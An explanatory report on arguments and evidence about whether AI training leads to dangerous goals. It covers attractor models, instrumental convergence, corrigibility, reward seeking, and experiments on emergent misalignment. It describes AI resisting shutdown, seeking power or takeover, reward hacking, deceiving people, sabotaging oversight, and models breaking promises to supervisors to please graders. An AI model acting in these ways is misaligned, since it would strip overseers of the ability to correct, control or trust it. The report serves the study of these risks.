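# Does a bad attractor for advanced AI make catastrophe inevitable, or do many interacting superintelligences change the outcome?

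## What is a bad attractor, and how is it supposed to lead to doom?

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Executives at some AI companies openly plan to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, argue that if anyone succeeds with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews their book and sets out the reasoning. Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the AI will pursue in a new setting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its makers or people in general want. They also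 expect it to win any fight with humanity.

Few researchers are so certain. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini of the arguments for catastrophic risk, describes a small and vocal group who think extinction is the default outcome, a larger debate among people who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and others who doubt even that. In this report, catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

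A common reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that a superintelligence would not be alone. Kraus points out that billions of capable AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) could already exist when the first superintelligence appears, and many of them might want to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to steer those agents either, and that the agents could cooperate with one another and exclude humans. The dispute is partly about whether the world will be unipolar, with one dominant superintelligence, or multipolar, with several of comparable power, and partly about whether having several would make catastrophe less likely.

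### The ball in the valley

An attractor is a state that a changing system moves towards from many starting points and then stays in. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever someone drops it, and it rolls back after a small nudge. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also at rest, but the slightest nudge makes it roll off and not return, so the top is not an attractor. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. A landscape with two valleys has two basins, and the ridge between them is the border.

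A single equation is enough to show how this works. It is an illustration and not a model of any AI:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

In the equation dx/dt = x − x³ + h, x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and h is a steady push from outside. Let +1 be the good state and −1 the bad one. With h = 0, the rate is zero at −1, 0 and +1, so the system can rest at any of these values. At x = 0.5 the rate is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so x rises towards +1. At x = −0.5 the rate is −0.375, so x falls towards −1. Without an outside push, the system therefore moves towards the good state if x starts above zero and towards the bad state if it starts below.

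A negative push favours the bad state. At h = −0.2 the good state moves down to about 0.88 and the ridge moves up to about 0.21, so fewer starting points lead to safety. When h falls below about −0.385, the good state and the ridge meet and vanish, and every starting point leads to the bad state. Klose, Karle and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, use the same equation for ice sheets and lakes and derive the threshold, which in this simple case is 2/(3√3). A system that has reached the bad state stays there when h returns to zero, and only a push above +0.385 is sure to get it out.

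To model a system with neighbours, we add a term k(m − x), which draws x towards the neighbours' average state m with strength k. With h = 0 and k = 1, the equation becomes dx/dt = m − x³. If the neighbours stay at +1, the rate is positive for every x below 1 and negative for every x above it, so x approaches +1 even if it starts at −1. If they stay at −1, x always approaches −1, so interaction can move a system into the bad state as well as out of it.

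With good neighbours, the bad state disappears only when the strength of the link, k, is above 0.25. At k = 0.1, a system that starts at −0.5 still settles in a bad state at about −0.89.

So far we have assumed that the neighbours stay fixed, which is optimistic. Suppose h = −0.5, a push strong enough to doom any isolated system. With k = 1 and neighbours fixed at +1, one system under this push settles at about 0.79 and is reasonably safe. But if the neighbours are under the same push, they sink too and lower the average. The whole group then ends at about −1.19, so links of the same strength no longer protect any of the systems.

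Researchers in other fields have studied versions of this problem. In the model of Klose and colleagues, one unit can make it easier for another to tip, make it harder, or tip it back to its earlier state. Garnier, Papanicolaou and Yang (2012), in *Large deviations for a mean field model of systemic risk*, added random shocks to a large group of such units and drew each towards the group average. Within a certain range of settings, a stronger pull made each unit safer but the whole group more likely to fail together. Alecio (2025), in *Noise induced Stability of a Mean-Field model of Systemic Risk*, gives the example of a power grid, where a substation can avoid failure by passing demand to other stations, at the risk of bringing down the entire grid. Such links steady a unit only while enough of the others still work. These models aren't evidence about AI, but they show that we can't infer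 safety just from there being many superintelligences, or doom just from the existence of a bad state.

### Three things people call an attractor

The word has at least three uses in this debate, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In the version of the idea most important to the argument for doom, an AI moves during training towards an attractor, which is a set of goals that the training favours. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high score more likely. Bales and colleagues describe two ways it can produce the wrong goals. First, the score may be a poor measure of what the designers want. In one boat-racing game, designers rewarded points, and the AI steered in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. Second, the score may be fine, but what the AI learns may carry over badly to new situations. One AI learned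 to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, and picked up shields because they helped against the monsters. It kept collecting shields even in places with no monsters. Such mistakes could lead to many different goals, but very different final goals tend to require the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. This tendency, called instrumental convergence, is the reason to expect a common destination.

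Other researchers use "attractor" to mean the behaviour that a model or a conversation settles into. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted every response into a list of numbers reflecting its content and style, and tracked how those numbers changed. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started in much the same region as those of other models, then drifted to a region specific to that model. Pairing different models brought their end points 23.6% closer together on average. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, so the coupling between these models is unequal, unlike the coupling in the equation above.

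The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" state. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4, the discussion moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four different developers reach this kind of state within the first half of a dialogue and stay there. That makes it an attractor by any reasonable standard. As far as anyone can tell, it is harmless, and it does not carry over to a new conversation, because talking does not change the trained model.

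The third use concerns a whole society. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2015) treats recessions, poverty traps and popular uprisings as systems that jump between stable states and can set each other off. In the model, a sudden change can spread from one country to the next, or it can skip a country that is disturbed too little to shift itself but passes on enough of the disturbance to tip a third. The paper is not about AI, but a society could slide into a bad condition in this way, through trade, competition and dependence, even if no AI had dangerous goals.

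### The argument in four steps

The case for doom by way of a bad attractor runs as follows:

1. A bad attractor exists. Training and self-improvement pull advanced AI towards dangerous goals from many starting points.
2. The AIs that matter fall into it.
3. One or more of them gain power that humans cannot take back.
4. Humans then suffer catastrophe.

Other writers divide the argument differently. Bales and colleagues ask why an AI would seek power, why it would succeed, why its success would be a catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such a system. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists weak points in the standard argument, starting with the claim that superhuman AIs will probably be goal-directed, followed by the claim that their goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Kraus's open questions are how hard alignment is, whether a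 misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The last question matters because people might use that time to change the answers to the first two.

A bad attractor can exist without every AI ending up in it. In the equation with h = 0, the bad state is always there, but half of all starting points never lead to it. Someone can therefore accept step 1 and still think that developers will keep AIs out of the basin, or that the few that fall in will lack the means to do irreversible harm.

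Either one AI or many could gain irreversible power. A single AI might do so through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. Bales and colleagues also describe how a large population of cooperating AIs could seize power together even if none of them were exceptional, since software is easy to copy. People might also hand power over willingly, for instance by giving an AI control of military drones because it flies them well. The claim that there will be many AIs therefore doesn't answer the argument without an account of what those AIs will do. The table lists the main versions of the argument.

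| Reply | Step in dispute | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Different makers and methods will produce different goals, so some AIs will turn out safe | 2 | The AIs do not share the cause of failure |
| Safe AIs will monitor and correct the others | 2 and 3 | Enough AIs are safe to begin with, and they have real influence |
| Rivals will block any AI that reaches for control | 3 | Defence is affordable, and the rivals do not join the attacker |
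| With many systems in use, people will see small failures and act before a large one | 2 and 3 | The early failures are visible and survivable |
| Powerful AIs that check one another will leave room for humans | 4 | Human survival is useful or valuable to some of them, or at least cheap |

None of these replies is an objection to step 1, and it is hard to see how one could be, since the number of AIs does not by itself change what a training process rewards. The coupled equation is a partial exception, in that a strong enough link to good neighbours removes the bad state for an individual. But the group still has a bad state, because if all its members are at −1, they stay there.

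### Where the chain can break

An argument with several steps can fail at any of them. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. It describes four main "survival stories" in which one of these premises is false. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In alignment, powerful AIs exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy us. In oversight, some AIs do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

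Either plateau stops the four-step argument before step 1. Alignment breaks it at step 1 or step 2, and oversight mostly at step 3. Even modest alignment would be enough, such as an AI interested only in obscure mathematics or one that left for space. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last, because companies would build new AIs they could use. They also consider a future in which AIs rule and humans live in something like a wildlife refuge. Whether that counts as survival depends on the definition. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices as doom, but not the loss of political control alone. Under the broader definition given above, a permanent loss of control is also a catastrophe.

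They picture the four stories as layers of Swiss cheese, where disaster has to pass through a hole in every layer. If each layer has a 50% chance of saving humanity once the ones before it have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets one in ten thousand. These inputs are stipulated, so the results don't measure the actual risk, but they do show how confident an optimist has to be. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of working must still give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working if the plateaus fail, to keep the risk down to 5%.

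Multiplying the figures is sound only because each one is the chance that a layer holds given that the earlier ones have already failed. It goes wrong when someone estimates the four chances separately. Suppose each layer alone would fail half the time, but whatever defeats alignment also makes oversight fail nine times in ten. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 11.25%, nearly double the 6.25% that the separate estimates would give. If a single cause defeated all four layers, the chance that all four fail would be 50%.

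Shared causes of this kind are easy to find. Cappelen and colleagues first say that the challenges to their four stories are structurally independent, but later concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Both depend on fallible people and tools, and an AI in strategic conflict with humanity is harder to align and harder to monitor. A sceptic makes the same mistake by giving each of the four steps towards doom a 50% chance and multiplying them to get a reassuring 6.25%. An AI able to hide bad goals from its developers is probably also better than most at gaining power, so step 3 becomes more likely once step 2 has happened.

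If ten AIs each have a 10% chance of becoming dangerous, and those chances are independent, there is a one in ten billion chance that all ten become dangerous and about a 65% chance that at least one does. If one shared flaw determines whether all ten become dangerous, both chances are 10%. Variety among AIs therefore makes catastrophe more likely if a single dangerous AI can do irreversible harm, but much less likely if the safe ones can contain it.

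Breaking this chain also wouldn't guarantee survival, because AI could lead to extinction in other ways. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort AI-driven extinction by who, if anyone, intends to kill: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five, and only one involves an AI that itself intends to kill.

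Cappelen and colleagues mention a multipolar survival story, in which several misaligned AIs fail to destroy humanity because they are locked in stable conflict. They treat it as an extreme case of oversight and say it has the same weakness. They argue that the balance between danger and protection will shift as new capabilities appear, and that over a long enough period one bad stretch is enough to destroy humanity. The risk depends heavily on the length of the period, which they set at a few thousand years. A constant yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up to about 63% over a thousand years, but only about 1% over ten.

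## Why might training lead advanced AI to dangerous goals?

AIs could end up with many different goals, so step 1 of the argument needs a reason to expect most of those goals to be dangerous. The oldest such reason is that very different goals can call for the same dangerous means. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess while it is switched off, so if it plans well enough it will resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. It also has reason to acquire more computers, which would improve its play, and to prevent changes to its goal, which would lead it to play less chess.

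The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) with two theses. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI need not be kind. The "instrumental convergence" thesis holds that AIs with many different final goals would likely pursue some of the same means, such as gaining resources, preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, thinking better and improving their technology. There are exceptions. For instance, an AI might accept its own end if it expected others to carry on its project.

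Neither thesis predicts what an AI will ultimately want. If they describe an attractor, it is in behavior rather than goals. They also assume an AI that plans ahead and cares about what happens in the world. An AI that cares only about its answer to the current question has little reason to keep itself running after it has answered.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model the world as a set of states with possible moves between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is the choice of moves that collects the most reward over time.

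In a small decision tree, an agent can go left, which leads only to state A, or right, to a junction where it can choose B, C or D. Only the final state earns a reward, and the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. A has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so the best policy goes left in those six and right in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same three-to-one ratio. If A means "switched off" and the other states are things the agent can do while it is running, most reward functions favour staying on. With 999 states on the right instead of three, only one order in a thousand would favour A.

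The general theorem applies when the outcomes on one side include a relabelled copy of all the outcomes on the other. In that case, for every reward function, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour the larger side as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as the best result an agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward in the tree is a random number between 0 and 1, that average is 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right.

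The theorem counts reward functions, but its counts are not probabilities, because developers do not choose rewards at random. A developer who gives A the highest reward whenever a person presses the stop button has chosen one of the six orders in which the agent goes left. The theorem also does not cover trained networks, because it assumes optimal policies and, as the paper notes, learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner later argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward changes a network during training but does not necessarily become the network's goal.

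*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Its result covers any decision-making method that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing its settings, including some quite clumsy methods. But the result is still about how many settings favor keeping options open, and training might produce the exceptions far more often than their number suggests. An agent can also keep its options open without taking over or harming anyone. The theorem is alarming only if some of the options involve control over people and the agent can reach them.

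### Goals nobody chose

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain how an AI's goals could differ from what its training rewarded, mainly by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped them do that when food was scarce. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewards could hardly have predicted this. The taste for sugar was a good stand-in for nutrition until people gained new options.

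They expect the same of AI. Many different inner drives would produce the behaviour that training rewards, and which ones the AI acquires depends on details that no developer controls. These drives lead to different behaviour once the AI can do things it could not do in training. In one of the book's thought experiments, a company trains a chatbot to delight its users, and a far more capable successor finds that artificial conversation partners satisfy its drives better than people do. The successor has no use for humans, though it doesn't hate them, and instrumental convergence gives it a reason to want the resources they live on.

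This argument treats the good outcome as a small target among a great many possible goals. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise that kind of reasoning as used for a different claim, that advanced AIs will probably fake good behaviour in training because so many different goals would lead them to do so. They point out that the same logic would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has learned to sort pictures into ten categories and is shown 1,000 new pictures. There are 10 to the power of 1,000 ways to label them, and only one is entirely right. Vastly more networks fit the training pictures and fail on the new ones than fit both. Trained networks do well on new pictures anyway, because training doesn't choose at random among all the networks that fit the training pictures.

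Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A sound version of the argument counts the settings of a network, or the programs it could implement, and gives simple ones more weight. By that count, networks that generalise well are common, so the argument no longer implies that learning will fail. But it also no longer shows that training will produce dangerous goals, because that depends on whether they are simpler, or easier for training to find, than the goals developers intend.

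Belrose and Pope are right that we can learn almost nothing from the number of bad goals alone. But their example is less reassuring than it looks, because the new pictures are of the same kind as the old ones. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a situation unlike anything in training, in which an AI could get what it wants without human approval. Success on familiar kinds of tests is only weak evidence of how an AI would behave in that situation.

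### Does alignment have a valley of its own?

Soares's earlier post *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022) describes a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Soares argues that when an AI has false beliefs or makes bad plans, its predictions fail and its bridges fall down. These failures all push it towards the same general skill at reasoning and planning, which makes that skill an attractor. An AI that builds excellent bridges for the wrong purpose meets no such failures. Alignment therefore has no attractor of its own, and an AI that seems well-behaved at a low level of ability could stop behaving well as it improves.

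Human history is again the main example. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with much the same brains, and they didn't become any more devoted to spreading their genes. Pope disputes the comparison in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), arguing that human progress sped up once people began passing what they had learned on to their children, which evolution had been unable to do through genes. AI developers already preserve what a model learns from one training step to the next, so AI has no similar bottleneck to remove. This weakens the case for a sudden jump, but less so the case for an asymmetry between capabilities and goals. That asymmetry could also develop slowly, although developers would then have more chances to intervene.

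Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, holds that there is a good attractor. In *Corrigibility* (2017), titled after the field's word for an AI's willingness to accept correction, Christiano considers an AI that tries to do what its overseers currently want. Because overseers want to know about mistakes and be able to fix them, Christiano argues, such an AI will help them find its flaws, including flaws in how well it understands them, and will build successors that do the same. Developers would then only have to start the AI somewhere in a broad basin around the good attractor, and later corrections would bring it closer.

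A simple model, again only an illustration, shows what this claim depends on. Let e be the error in an AI's goals, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. In each round of development, people reduce e by 0.4 × e × (1 − e), with the factor (1 − e) included because an AI with worse goals cooperates less. New training then adds a fixed amount of error, d. At d = 0.04, the basin is very broad, and the error settles at about 0.11 if it starts anywhere below about 0.89. At d = 0.08, it settles at about 0.28, and only if it starts below about 0.72. When d is above 0.1, there is no basin, and even an AI that starts with perfect goals drifts until it stops cooperating. The basin Christiano describes may therefore exist at today's pace of development but disappear during rapid self-improvement, when each round could add much more error.

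In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky objects to the factor (1 − e), which treats cooperation as something that fades gradually. He argues that accepting correction conflicts with goal-directed planning, because an AI with almost any goal will achieve less of it if people switch it off or change it. A small flaw in the AI's wish to be corrected could then be enough for it to start protecting that flaw. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in a paper also called *Corrigibility*, had already examined ways to design an AI to be indifferent to whether people shut it down, and found none that met all their requirements. But Christiano's AI wants to help its overseers, so shutdown isn't an obstacle if they ask for it. The disagreement is over whether training can produce that motive in a form that survives the AI's growing ability to plan.

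### Planning and imitation

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes 2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) built by any method known so far would be ruthless. By "ruthless", Byrnes means that the AI would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its ends, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. Byrnes agrees that a random object is almost certainly not a ruthless sociopath, so the argument does not rest on counting possibilities. But an AI that can run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, is not a random object, and something has to explain how it finds the very rare actions that work.

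Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do this, and programmers built them to find whatever scores highest, by any means available. This search distorts harmless-sounding objectives. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". The other explanation is imitation. Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text, after which it can act much as a person would. Most people aren't ruthless, so an AI that imitates them isn't either.

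The danger arises, according to Byrnes, because imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans have already done. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years with no outside data. To build up new sciences as humanity did, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that only testing whether the ideas work would stop errors from piling up. Over the centuries, that test would shape the models more and more, and the influence of human writing would fade. On his view, developers will either make language models into full consequentialists or reach superintelligence by another route that is consequentialist from the start.

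A reader objected in the comments that humans would pass the box test too. Humans invent things and pursue goals, and most still have a conscience, so a good enough imitator of humans might acquire all three traits. Byrnes replies that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning process that changed him, at least for a subject outside its training data. The argument depends heavily on this claim about the limits of present methods.

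Byrnes also holds that today's language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation. Developers have also put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of it on about 10,500 chips, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The model's abilities kept improving as the company added computing power, with no sign of levelling off. The report leaves open how much of the final ability came from imitation, but it shows that developers are adding consequentialist training on top of imitation, as Byrnes expects, and that this is making their models more capable. Whether it also makes them ruthless is a separate question. Byrnes's own conclusion applies only if no one invents a technique that gives AI something like human social instincts, and Byrnes hopes someone will.

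### Must a dangerous AI have a single goal?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that people who think training must lead to power-seeking have mistaken a vague conceptual argument for a proof. He objects to its assumption that an AI is a pure maximiser, pursuing one narrow goal in a calculating way. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from human text, and that later training mostly selects among these characters rather than creating a new goal.

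Amodei's essay describes several ways a humanlike mind could become destructive. A model might learn from the many stories in which AIs rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve to die because of how they treat animals. It might conclude that it is inside a video game where the aim is to defeat all other players. Amodei considers outcomes like these plausible enough to justify serious precautions, and rejects only the claim that they are inevitable.

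Part of this objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who use their comparison with evolution to argue that an AI will have a tangle of odd preferences rather than one tidy goal. The power-seeking theorem doesn't require a single goal either. If an agent in the decision tree has ten goals and adds up how well each final state serves them, the total is also a reward function, and three-quarters of its relabelled versions still favour going right.

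The objection is stronger for an AI that does not choose actions by adding up the value of their results. People keep promises to their own disadvantage, and they behave differently at work and at home. An AI made of humanlike characters might refuse to steal because stealing is out of character, without weighing what it would gain. Neither the theorem nor the chess robot example covers such an AI. On Byrnes's account of planning, however, this character comes from imitation, and long training for results will wear it away. Amodei's reading of the evidence comes from inside a company that sells these models but has also studied them more closely than almost any outsider could. He is describing today's models and Byrnes is describing their successors, so both could be right.

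The disagreement between Amodei and Byrnes affects how much protection having many AIs would provide. On Amodei's account, AIs would go wrong for peculiar reasons, and those from different developers would often go wrong in different ways, so when one AI fails, a rival might still behave well. If Byrnes is right, every sufficiently powerful AI built with current methods has the same flaw, whoever makes it.

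### What spreads during reinforcement learning

Most of this debate has relied on analogies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a quantitative framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the pressures in reinforcement learning (RL) that make a model's trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on real training runs.

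The underlying idea resembles natural selection, and biology's replicator equation expresses it in a simple form:

change in p = η × p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

Here p is the share of the model's attempts that show the trait, η is the learning speed, R₁ is the average score of attempts with the trait, and R₀ is the average score of attempts without it. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.5 and the learning speed is 0.1, a trait that appears in half of all attempts gains one percentage point in a step, while one that appears in 1% of them gains only about 0.04 points. A trait that never appears gains nothing, because there are no attempts with it to reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue that a model's character before reinforcement learning strongly influences the result. That lends some support to Amodei, if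 the good traits start out common and don't lower the model's score.

The trait that worries researchers most is reward seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The boat that circled for points was reward hacking, but it had no representation of being scored. A reward seeker thinks about what will score well and acts on that. It may even behave perfectly. For example, a model might notice that it could rig a programming test, reason that the grader would probably catch it, and write honest code. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect such models. Wanting reward is a simple goal, and it leads directly to the behaviour that training reinforces, without the model having to work out why a high score would be useful. The same reasoning makes it plausible that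 models will develop other goals tied to whatever gets their behaviour selected.

The framework yields a prediction about variety. For a fixed amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks should favour strategies that work across all of them, and reward seeking is one. A made-up case shows why. A model divides a fixed amount of practice equally among N kinds of task. In 1% of its attempts it begins by working out what the grader wants, and at first this scores better than tackling the task directly. Practice on a task improves the direct approach until the difference is gone. Suppose that the habit of thinking about the grader carries over fully from one kind of task to another, and that direct skill does not carry over at all. With suitable units, training multiplies the odds of reward seeking by e to the power G, where

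G = N × (1 − e^(−10/N))

With one kind of task, G is about 1, and reward seeking rises from 1% to only 2.7% of attempts, because the model soon masters the task and thinking about the grader stops helping. With ten kinds of task, G is 6.3 and reward seeking reaches 85% of attempts. With 100 kinds, it reaches 99%, because the model never gets enough practice at any one of them for the direct approach to work as well.

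*Physics of RL*, an earlier and more detailed toy model, supports the same conclusion. The rarer reward seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it becomes dominant, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Reward seeking can also become dominant without an initial advantage if the AI gets better at it quickly enough.

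This argument depends on reward seeking transferring between tasks better than direct skill does. If both transfer equally well, the number of tasks makes no difference in the made-up case, and the share stays at 2.7%. If neither transfers, the share never rises above that. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, is also useful almost everywhere. The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that a model's growing skill at a task doesn't help it think about the grader. It recommends measuring the transfer in small models before drawing conclusions about large ones.

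The condition about variety is easier to check. Reflection AI trained its model on many kinds of tasks, including software engineering, mathematics, science, web search and professional office work, and any developer who wants a general-purpose agent has a reason to do the same. If variety does favour reward seeking, it will do so at many companies at once, so having several developers will offer little protection.

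A reward-seeking model would not necessarily try to take over. If it only wants a good score on its present task, it has little reason to plan a coup. But if it cares about its scores far into the future, it is in the position of Omohundro's chess robot, and would benefit from controlling the grader, the computers and anyone who might interfere with them. The mathematics does not show which kind of model training will produce. In practice, it is also uncertain whether training reliably makes models seek reward. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reward seeking increased over a training run of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce the effect in an open model, Olmo 3.

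## What do experiments show about bad attractors in current models?

Nobody can yet train a superintelligence and watch where its goals settle, but researchers can push today's language models in a bad direction and measure how far they go. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave the finished model further training) on a small set of about 6,000 examples. In these, a user asked for help with a programming task, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

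*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. Models trained on secure code written for the same requests behaved normally. So did models trained on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to make models misbehave. Betley and colleagues suspected that the implied motive made the difference, since an assistant that secretly adds security holes to a user's program is probably malicious.

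*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in three families of models, including one model with only half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. One sceptical reader of the paper noted that an open model, Qwen-2.5, gave misaligned answers only 4% to 6% of the time after training on the original data, and that the most dramatic results came from questions that were hand-picked or resembled the training data. Other training data has stronger effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of 40% in models with 14 billion parameters, and almost all of these models' answers still made sense.

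### Villains from the web

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI investigated why training a model on code would change its behavior on other subjects. They repeated the experiment with bad advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

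To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, then narrowed these down to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest is usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

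Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from human text, some of them malicious. A malicious character is likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character is an easy way to fit the new examples, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose parameters anyone can download. They traced the features to web pages and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits Amodei's view that later training mostly selects among characters a model has already learned.

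### Cheating and pleasing the grader

Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but they can accidentally reward cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat in reinforcement learning similar to the company's own, and found that misbehaviour spread beyond the training tasks. They substantially reduced the spread with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. This works because learning to cheat with permission is less likely to give a model the character of a cheat. However, Dubiński and colleagues note that after later training with human feedback, a model still misbehaved in certain contexts.

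OpenAI's own test of cheating had a milder result. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, and it gave no misaligned answers to their main set of questions. But it deceived people more often than before, was more likely to sabotage oversight, and had a more active toxic persona feature, so a developer who asked only the main questions would have missed the change.

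A model may also become a reward seeker, and its behaviour won't show this as long as good work scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to detect it. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a task it could not finish without that tool.

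An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned from invented documents that graders reward finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that they reward honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Without the invented documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the copy that had learned that graders reward finishing. The same trend appeared across 14 programming tests with harmless differences of style. The models increasingly followed the grader, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed little.

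The researchers checked the method on models that others had trained to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, reports that this training raised the gap on one measure from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The gap grew far less in Kimi K2.5, where the training had produced a weaker tendency to cheat.

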